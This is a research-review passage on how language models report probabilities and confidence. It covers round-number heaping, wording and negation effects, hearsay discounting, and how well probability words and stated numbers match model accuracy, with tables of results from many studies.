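A floor of 0.01 on reported probabilities does little harm in a single case but can badly distort a total. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the model reports 0.01 for each, the expected number of failures comes out as 10 instead of 0.1.

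Token probabilities aren't confined to a grid, but they can mislead near 0 and 1. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B judge which of two European parties was further to the right. Seventy-four percent of Luna's token probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 percent of Qwen's. They also found Luna's probabilities less well calibrated than Jev's on all eight tasks they compared, so a value near 0 from Luna is poor evidence that an event is nearly impossible. OpenAI also returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. Some points on a nine-point scale therefore have no probability, and an evaluator who enters zero for them treats those answers as impossible without evidence.

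Prompts can also restrict answers at the ends of the scale. The instructions for forecasting models in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) forbid an answer of 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain. They also tell models to make fine distinctions, but their example, telling 0.6 from 0.7, is a coarse one. If a model never answers 0 under such a prompt, that is not evidence of how it would answer without these instructions.

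Asking for odds instead of percentages can change people's answers enormously, as in the surveys about human extinction. Researchers could run a similar comparison on models, using events with known probabilities, such as lottery wins, to see which format gives more accurate answers.

### Where the round numbers come from

Dai and Wang favor the explanation that models round because round numbers are common in their training text. As evidence, they cite the token probabilities of two models at the point where the confidence number begins. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 received 92 percent of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94 percent for Qwen3-235B. These figures also rose and fell with the share of multiples of 5 in the written answers. But a model draws its written answers from its token probabilities, so the two would match whatever caused the rounding. The results show that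 the preference is present before the model picks a number, but they don't show whether it came from the training text.

Models' preference for certain numbers must depend on which numbers usually follow words such as "confidence" or "grade", not only on how common each number is overall. The number 50 almost certainly appears in ordinary text more often than 95, yet models rarely say that they are 50 percent confident. The preference is closer to a learned convention, which would explain why the favorite was 65 for essays and 90 or 95 for summaries. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a similar tendency in models that grade text, which often give certain scores whatever they are grading.

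Later training may explain why the heaps are so high on the scale. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite research suggesting that the reward models used to score responses in this training give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, regardless of their quality. This would push answers toward the top of the scale, but it wouldn't explain why they are 95 more often than 94 or 96.

The way models split numbers into tokens could also explain the heaping. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, while recent Llama models have a single token for each whole number up to 999. If the splitting caused the heaping, the two families should differ markedly. In Dai and Wang's tests, multiples of 5 made up 92 to 95 percent of the Qwen models' answers and 89 to 90 percent of the LLaMA models', so splitting is unlikely to be the main cause. Qwen's digit-by-digit splitting also makes their token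 analysis of Qwen hard to interpret, because the first token of "95" would be only "9".

A stated confidence may still be more than a habitual phrase. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced part of the internal activity of Google's Gemma model with average values, either just after its answer or just before its confidence report. The change disrupted the confidence it reported. A number chosen only because it often follows the word "confidence" should not depend on activity at the point where the answer ends. A model may well compute something about its answer and then express it in one of a few familiar numbers, much as people do when they round.

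In a forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, asking models to avoid round numbers did not make them more accurate. The Brier score was 0.011 worse than with the plain prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary rounding adds so little to the Brier score that removing it could hardly have produced a visible gain.

More skilled human forecasters tend to give finer-grained probabilities. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research in which typical forecasters favored multiples of 10 percent, while the best ones distinguished single percentage points. The best forecasters probably used finer numbers because they had finer judgments to express. But a prompt can make a model write 73 instead of 70 without improving the judgment behind the number.

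## How question wording shifts probabilities

Describing the same event differently can change the reported probability, even when the answer format stays the same. Such effects can be large in opinion surveys. For example, support for free speech depended on whether the question said "allow" or "forbid". Researchers can test probability questions more strictly by checking whether the answers to two wordings are coherent.

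When a model gives different probabilities for two wordings of a question, the difference is an error only if both wordings describe the same event and the same evidence. "You learned that the road is closed" and "someone said that the road is closed" describe different evidence, so a careful person would answer the two questions differently.

### Support theory and its rivals

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain wording effects in human judgment. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

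$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

A general description brings less to mind than a list of the things it covers. Suppose three evenly matched teams remain in a tournament, and each team's name evokes a support of 1. The phrase "one of the other teams" might evoke only 1.5. A fan would then give one team a probability of 1/2.5, or 40 percent, and the other two together 60 percent. Those answers sum to 100 percent, but if the fan judges each team separately, the three answers sum to 120 percent. If the question names the other two teams, an effect called unpacking might raise their support to 1.8 and their combined probability to 64 percent.

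A different account produces two of these three patterns without any role for wording. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe the Bayesian sampler, a model in which people call a few instances to mind and blend them with a starting assumption of 50 percent. If *p* is the underlying belief and *w* is the weight of the starting assumption, the average report is

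$$r = (1-w)\,p + \frac{w}{2}.$$

For *n* outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility, the reports sum to 1 + *w*(*n*/2 − 1). The sum is exactly 1 for two outcomes and more than 1 for three. The formula predicts no unpacking effect, so unpacking is a better test of support theory than these sums are.

The starting assumption may also depend on how many outcomes the question presents, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. A yes/no question about one team suggests an even split between two outcomes, while a question that lists three teams suggests a third for each. Becker and colleagues found a similar effect with inflation scales, where an even division among the intervals accounted for about a third of the average answer.

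Yes-saying, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. In Krosnick's theory of satisficing, it is a shortcut, since agreeing takes less effort than looking for reasons to disagree. It would raise the probability a model gives both to the statement that an event will happen and to the statement that it won't, so the two probabilities would sum to more than 1. A pull toward 50 percent would leave that sum at 1, so an evaluator can distinguish the two biases by asking about both statements.

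### Asking AI researchers for dates or for probabilities

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers on when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers named the years by which the chance of this happening would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Others gave the chance of it happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both groups were giving points on the same curve of probability over time, but their answers differed on every prediction question in the survey.

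Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same effect in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed dates, so the two groups' forecasts for 20 years ahead fell on opposite sides of 50 percent. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

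Some of the gap may come from the curve fitting, because the two groups supplied different points on the curve. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

Changing the event's description had an even larger effect. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, but not until 2116 when it was about the automation of every occupation. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the second event should happen soon after the first, if not before it.

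This comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than the one between dates and probabilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers considered four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Support theory suggests that this could matter because specific occupations bring to mind specific obstacles. Some researchers may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

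The effect of fixing dates rather than probabilities does not appear in every survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience. They found no significant difference between the fixed-date and fixed-probability versions of the question in the date at which people's fitted forecasts reached 50 percent.

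The raw answers differ at the upper end. The median researcher answered 70 percent when asked how likely the event was by 2100, but answered 2100 when asked for the year by which it would be 90 percent likely. The public's answers were further apart, at 60 percent by 2100 in one version and 90 percent by 2075 in the other. One likely cause is that people who received fixed probabilities could not answer "never". The public's median estimate of the chance that the event never happens was 25 percent, and someone who believes that cannot honestly name a year by which it is 90 percent likely.

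### Ten questions about the same text

Li and colleagues tested language models for several of these human patterns at once. They used 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions with excerpts from the relevant study. Exactly one of three labels applied to each of these 160 items. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked which label was right.

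They compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities directly, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, run with its reasoning switched off. For Qwen, they recorded the token probability of "yes". For the questions about a label and its negation, they also recorded Qwen's verbalized probability.

In one item, the first sentence says that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse. The second says that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Of 100 people who labeled this pair, 3 chose entailment, 37 neutral and 60 contradiction. In the table, those shares serve as a coherent set of probabilities, to which we add Jev's average error for each kind of question, rounded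 to whole points. The last column is an illustration, not Jev's actual answers to this item.

| Question | Coherent answer (percent) | With Jev's average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Is it entailment? | 3 | 8 |
| Is it neutral? | 37 | 42 |
| Is it contradiction? | 60 | 65 |
| Is it not entailment? | 97 | 98 |
| Is it not neutral? | 63 | 64 |
| Is it not contradiction? | 40 | 41 |
| Is it neutral or contradiction? | 97 | 93 |
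| Is it entailment or contradiction? | 63 | 59 |
| Is it entailment or neutral? | 40 | 36 |

In the last column, "entailment" and "not entailment" sum to 106 percent, and the three single labels sum to 115 percent. "Not entailment" gets 98 percent, but "neutral or contradiction", which is the same event, gets 93 percent. "Entailment" and "neutral or contradiction" sum to 101 percent because their errors cancel, so an evaluator who checked only that pair would conclude that the model was almost perfectly coherent.

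Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent answers must average one third for single labels and two thirds for their complements. The actual averages over all 160 items were as follows.

| Measure | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
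| "The label is Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |
| Average size of the negation error | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Sum of the three single labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Pairs with "yes" to X and to not X (of 480) | 0 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to X and to not X (of 480) | 0 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

A model's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, and the negation error is how far the sum is from 1. Jev's negation error is 0.064. Random variation between runs would produce an error of only about 0.013, so most of Jev's error is systematic.

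Jev's probabilities for the three parts sum to 1.14, which matches the human pattern. But neither model showed the unpacking effect. Naming the two remaining labels instead of saying "not X" lowered Jev's probability by 0.050 and Qwen's token probability by 0.063.

A pull toward 50 percent explains part of Jev's pattern. It would raise answers about single labels and lower answers about complements by the same amount. A weight of *w* = 0.28 on 50 percent gives the observed average of 0.380 for single labels and predicts 0.620 for complements. Jev's average for "Y or Z" was close to that, at 0.624, but its average for "not X" was 0.674. A constant pull of this size would also never give an answer below 14 percent, while Jev's answers go down to 1 percent. Yes-saying doesn't fit the pattern either, since it should have raised all three averages.

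Jev was least coherent when it was unsure. Its negation error averaged 0.142 when its answer about the single label was within 20 points of 50 percent, and 0.018 when it was at least 40 points away. Qwen's token probabilities didn't show the same improvement with confidence. They averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", although the two should sum to 1. Qwen therefore leaned toward answering "no", the opposite of yes-saying.

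Qwen's verbalized probabilities leaned slightly toward "yes", so the direction of the error depended on how the researchers read the probability from the same model. Rounding affects the size of these errors because Qwen's verbalized answers cluster at 0.05 and 0.95. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, so a model that gives 0.05 to one and 0.95 to the other is coherent, but a model that gives 0.95 to both has an error of 0.90. Qwen's verbalized probabilities missed by more than 0.1 in 12 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for Jev's, but Qwen's misses were much larger.

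Some of the apparent trouble with negation may be general sensitivity to phrasing. Jev's answers to the two descriptions of the same complement differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation error. Li and colleagues did not test simple rewordings that preserve the logic, which would have shown how much of the error comes from negation itself.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

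Earlier models were often incoherent in human ways. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, for example

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

Under the Bayesian sampler, this sum is *w*/2 because it has one more positive term than negative terms. The models' errors followed that pattern, as people's do, and were smaller in larger models. Li and colleagues also cite 2024 consistency checks in which models' forecasts failed on negation and ordering.

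In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) repeated classic survey experiments, including tests of yes-saying, on language models of the time. The models mostly failed to reproduce the human results, and their answers could change in response to typing errors that should make no difference to a person.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran similar checks on real forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test. They asked about events and their complements, about increasingly strict thresholds, and about the same event in different words. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B on 10 scenarios of each type. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios of each type.

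| Model | Question | Answer (percent) | Related question | Answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35 | China does not | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass | 60 | At least 75% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict | 3 | Death toll reaches four figures | 10 |
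| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 | 70 | Below $140 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nvidia's share price closes below $140 | 30 | Below $130 | 60 |

When the same questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma in one scenario out of 30. Both models can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers. Asking the questions together resembles the income survey in which interviewers pointed out contradictions to respondents. It makes the answers more consistent, but a model could achieve that by fitting every later answer to a poor first one.

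Random variation between runs could explain some of the failures in separate conversations, because Filbry and colleagues counted any contradiction, even of a single point. The threshold in a question may also convey information. A question about Nvidia falling below $140 could suggest that the price is already close to that level, just as survey respondents may take the intervals on a scale as a hint about what is normal. Each answer could then be reasonable on its own, but anyone who used both would still have contradictory numbers.

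In a study that let GPT-5 see some of its earlier answers, the model looked far more coherent than people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used a survey in which Americans judged whether Trump or Biden would win particular states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one respondent, with that person's age, sex, education and home state.

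When people gave probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state, the sum differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.00004, equivalent to a handful of one-percentage-point errors in 1,659 pairs. Support theory predicts that the probabilities of complementary events sum to 1 on average, but it allows individual sums to fall above or below 1, so the human figure doesn't refute it. People's sums are also closer to 1 when one statement explicitly negates the other, which "Biden wins" doesn't do for "Trump wins".

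The difference was larger for four-way splits, such as the four possible combinations of winners in Ohio and Missouri. The sum of people's four answers differed from 1 by 1.25 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.001. Four probabilities can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so most of the human sums must have been far too high. A pull toward 50 percent can't explain this by itself, because answering 50 percent to all four would give a sum of 2, which is only 1 too high.

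When GPT-5 estimated the probability of two events both happening, 19 percent of its answers were higher than its probability for one of the events alone, compared with 59 percent of people's answers. The layout of the experiment may explain why GPT-5 made these errors but was nearly perfect on the other test. GPT-5 had access to only its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its answer about Biden was available when it answered about Trump. But when it answered questions about combinations, its answers about single states were no longer available, except during the first few. This fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that models are much more coherent when related answers are in view. A fair test of GPT-5's coherence would put each question in a separate conversation.

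### Wording that carries information

Some changes of wording should move a probability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it. For example, the description might mention wet ground and open umbrellas, as evidence for a statement about rain. Jhang also wrote a further fact that made the statement more or less likely, and introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Each model gave probabilities with and without the further fact in separate conversations, and Jhang measured how far the answer moved in the expected direction.

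In 13 of 15 setups, models shifted their probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when the fact came from an unnamed person. The table shows seven of the setups. A reversal is a shift in the wrong direction.

| Model | Movement after "you learned" (points) | Reduction after "someone said" (points) | Reversals, "you learned" (percent) | Reversals, "someone said" (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
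| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 17.3 |

The reduction is what a sensible reader would show, because hearsay can be false. Suppose the new fact had probability *u* before anyone mentioned it and *q* after the remark. If the remark matters only as evidence for the fact, then

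$$\frac{\text{movement after "someone said"}}{\text{movement after "you learned"}} = \frac{q-u}{1-u}.$$

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the ratio is 19.9/25.3, or 79 percent. If the fact had a 20 percent chance beforehand, the remark raised it to about 83 percent. Whether that increase is too large depends on the speaker. Jhang did not collect human answers to the same questions to compare with the model's.

The rise in reversals is harder to justify. The ratio can't be negative as long as the remark makes the fact more likely, so discounting alone should never reverse a movement. Jhang concludes that reporting a fact as hearsay can change the direction of a model's response as well as its size. But random variation can also reverse a smaller movement more easily, and reversals rose by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

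Restating a 60 percent chance of success as a 40 percent chance of not succeeding adds no information, but it can change a model's advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims in both versions. The recommendation changed in 32 percent of cases, and in 33 percent for GPT-5. Nearly all the changes were between a definite answer and "uncertain", and the models switched between yes and no in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Because the prompt supplied the probability, these results don't show whether wording also changes the models' own estimates.

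### Which human effects recur

People tend to give three or more parts probabilities that total more than 1. Jev does the same, but Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the parts total less than 1. The human tendency is barely visible in Qwen's verbalized probabilities and absent in GPT-5's, at least when its recent answers are in context. The unpacking effect reverses in both models that Li and colleagues tested for it, which counts against support theory as a description of how these models respond. Only some of the results show yes-saying. Jev accepts single labels too readily, and Qwen accepts negations too readily in its verbalized answers, but Qwen's token probabilities lean toward "no".

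Most of the newer models that Jhang tested give hearsay less weight, as people are known to do. The gap between fixed dates and fixed probabilities has so far been found only in people, and not in every case. Evaluators could test for it in models with the AI researchers' own questions, asking each version in a separate conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier answer.

The human results therefore help evaluators choose which wordings to test, but they don't reliably predict the direction of the error. Evaluators can't apply a correction estimated from people, or from another model, to a new model. Even for a single model, a correction for token probabilities could make verbalized probabilities worse.

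## Probability words and probability numbers

An evaluator can ask for a word such as "likely" instead of a number. This avoids some faults of numerical answers, such as clustering at 95%, but someone then has to decide what probability each word stands for. People disagree about that, and a language model uses the same word for different probabilities in different tasks.

### What readers take a word to mean

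In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In 1964 he proposed fixed numerical meanings for a handful of phrases. His table, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces, puts "almost certain" at 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" at 75 percent, give or take 12. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that ordinary readers in later surveys partly agreed with him.

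The standard numerical values for probability words come from Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies of 52 expressions in 1990. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes the result as broad agreement between groups of people on most words. The main exception is "possible", which some readers place near 0 percent and others near 50, so its average of about 37 percent describes few of them.

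Even the averages are awkward to use, because the norms for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85 percent, not 100. Under these norms, the probability of rain is 15 points higher when a forecaster calls a dry day "unlikely" than when the forecaster calls rain "likely".

The event being described also affects how people interpret a probability word. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

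Probability words can also imply a recommendation. A doctor who gives a treatment a 30 percent chance of working could say there is "some chance" it will help, which sounds like a reason to try it, or that it is "doubtful" it will help, which sounds like a reason not to. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, warn that these implied recommendations are a particular problem for intelligence agencies, which are supposed to inform policy without recommending it.

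Still, words have advantages. Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells found in 1996 that verbal measures of uncertainty sometimes predicted people's choices better than numerical ones. Ulmer and colleagues mention a possible reason, which is that people process words more intuitively, while numbers prompt formal reasoning. Someone who has read that an operation fails in 10 percent of cases may repeat "10 percent" when asked for a number, yet feel that failure is "fairly likely" and refuse the operation. A word can also be the more honest answer when nobody could work out a precise probability.

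### Fixed tables of words and ranges

Many organizations have followed Kent and published a table. NATO's defines "likely" as 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" as 10 to 40 percent. Mandel and Irwin tested it on 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. After seeing the table, each person read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which expressed the probability as a word, a range, or both. Each person then gave a best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

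| Forecast | Best estimate within NATO's range (percent) | Answers of exactly 50 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 39.9 | 23.3 |
| Word and range | 69.0 | 5.5 |
| Range only | 69.2 | 2.6 |

Among people who received only a word, the median answer was about 50 for both "likely" and "unlikely". Those who had seen the table without its numbers did not give clearly worse best estimates than the others, so publishing the ranges apparently did little to improve estimates when the forecast itself omitted them.

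The wording of the forecast may have exaggerated the problem. It said it was likely or unlikely that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and a reader who saw no other number could have taken "half" to mean 50 percent. The comparison also favors the numerical forecasts, because they kept the correct range on the screen while people answered, when the table was no longer visible. Only about half of the participants had gone back to review the table. Those who did gave better answers to the word-only forecasts, but still did worse than people who saw the range. Perhaps more surprisingly, three in ten people who saw the range gave an estimate outside it.

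The UN's climate panel has a similar table. Mandel and Irwin describe experiments by Budescu and colleagues in which people read sentences from the panel's reports. Readers' interpretations matched the intended meanings better when each sentence included the numerical range, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]", than when they could look it up in a separate table. A later study found the same advantage in samples from 24 countries.

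### How models read other people's words

Research on language models often conflates three tasks: interpreting a probability word that someone else wrote, choosing a word for the model's own uncertainty, and stating that uncertainty as a number. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might correctly report that readers take "likely" to mean about 70 percent, yet use the word for answers that are right only 40 percent of the time.

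Petridis and colleagues tested how 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, interpret probability expressions. They asked each model for the probability of an event described with each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". In one version, the model had to reply with a single whole number. Each model answered ten times per expression.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They placed most other words somewhat higher than the human norms. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to about 96 percent, compared with 85 for people, so each word was about 5 points higher on average. Coherent answers for this pair would sum to 100, so the models' answers are more coherent than the human norms. The models seemed to exceed the norms by more for negative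 words such as "improbable" than for positive ones, but the average difference was only 2 points and could be due to chance. The human norms are more than 35 years old, and usage may have shifted since then.

The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, since it described 50 as a coin flip and gave no other reference point between 0 and 100.

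In a second version, the model also had to give a reason. Most models' answers became more stable, but the models disagreed more with each other, and two of the smaller ones made strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50 percent, and once at 90 after reversing the scale. In several runs, gpt-oss-20b put "certain" or "almost certain" near zero because it had estimated how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing. These results are little evidence of whether reasoning helps, because the prompt listed the number before the reason, and a model that followed that order wrote its number before explaining it.

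### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's words and numbers matched. They gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials.

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of values. If it uses *k* values, spaced as well as possible, each covers an interval 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance from the middle of an interval is a quarter of its width:

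$$\text{smallest average error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}.$$

A model that ignored the input and always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25.

| Model | Distinct values used | Smallest possible error (points) | Actual error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
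| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family. Even GPT-5.5 lost about as much as a perfectly consistent model would if it had only five or six evenly spaced phrases to choose from. By comparison, rounding every number to the nearest 10 gives an average error of 2.5 points.

Petridis and colleagues conclude that readers will underestimate the probability a model means when it calls a side effect "unlikely". That follows only if the model uses the word for its own estimates the same way it interprets the word in isolation. The round trip doesn't show whether it does, because the researchers supplied the starting number.

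### When the model has its own view of the statement

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that models have trouble keeping someone else's uncertainty separate from the models' own knowledge. The study used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. It tested 14 expressions, such as "likely", on 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4 and Gemini.

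When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the overall pattern of human answers better than individual people did. The measure rewards giving the most common human answer every time, which makes this result less impressive.

The researchers then used statements about well-known facts, some true and some false. The task was still to judge what the speaker thought, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. Yet the six best models assigned the same expressions probabilities that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. The gap also appeared with 400 more statements, ranging from about 6 to 17 points in nine of the ten models.

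Nobody appears to have repeated this test on newer models. The nearest evidence is indirect. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to predict where a person will look for an object that was moved while they were away. People's own knowledge of where the object is tends to bias their answers to this classic puzzle. GPT-5 showed no such bias, while GPT-4o did worse on the task. But the puzzle is famous and has a definite answer, and a model could solve it and still read "possible" differently in true and false sentences. Petridis and colleagues' test can't reveal the effect either, because it presented the words without any statement.

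The effect matters for evaluation because many studies use one model to score another model's hedges, such as "probably" and "might". The scoring prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instructs the scoring model to judge only tone and use no outside knowledge. Belem and colleagues gave models a similar task, asking explicitly about the speaker's view, but the models' answers still depended on whether the statement was true.

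### Words for a model's own uncertainty

A model's probability words could be useful even if they don't mean what they mean to people, as long as the model uses them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and measured the model's confidence as the share of repeat answers that did not contradict the original. For each hedge, they averaged that confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it. If the sentences with "probably" averaged 70 percent, that became the value of "probably" for that model and task.

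The next table shows how far these values were, on average, from the confidence behind new sentences with the same hedge.

| Model | New questions from the same set (points) | Questions from a different set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are not necessarily a good sign, because its hedges all had nearly the same value. A table of those values would transfer well but would barely distinguish one hedge from another.

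For most models, the value of a hedge was higher on question sets the model found easier. Some of this would happen even if the model used its words consistently. If it wrote "likely" whenever its confidence was between 60 and 90 percent, its average confidence when using the word might be 85 percent on an easy set and 65 percent on a hard one.

The ranking of the hedges seemed more stable than their values, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

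Training can bring a model's words closer to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models on their own answers, with hedges added from a table of human norms. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means a perfect match, the untrained models scored 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. With the hedges worked into the sentences, the trained models scored 0.71 to 0.79. A different set of hedges worked equally well. But the training matches words to consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to call it "certain".

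### Words and numbers for the same answer

In the largest comparison, words did better than numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions, using a prompt that asked for both a numerical uncertainty score and hedges in ordinary words. Another model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, converted the hedges into numbers. On average, these converted scores beat both the stated numbers and the token probabilities by roughly 10 percent, in calibration and in separating right answers from wrong ones.

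The scoring model may account for part of that advantage. LLaMA-4-Maverick was among the more accurate models on these questions. If it gave lower scores to hedged answers that it identified as wrong, as Belem and colleagues' results suggest it might, the hedges would seem to predict accuracy better than they do. Tao and colleagues checked the scoring only on a small scale. They also found that the scoring model assigned high uncertainty to small models' replies that did not follow the instructions. Many of those replies were wrong, so these scores improved the results for words even though the replies contained no meaningful hedging.

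*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared words and numbers without needing a scoring model and found little difference. Four models, without step-by-step reasoning, rated their answers on a scale of ten labeled classes and on a scale from 0 to 100. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. The two kinds of rating agreed only partly. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98 percent of the time, which made its numbers useless, but its labels still varied.

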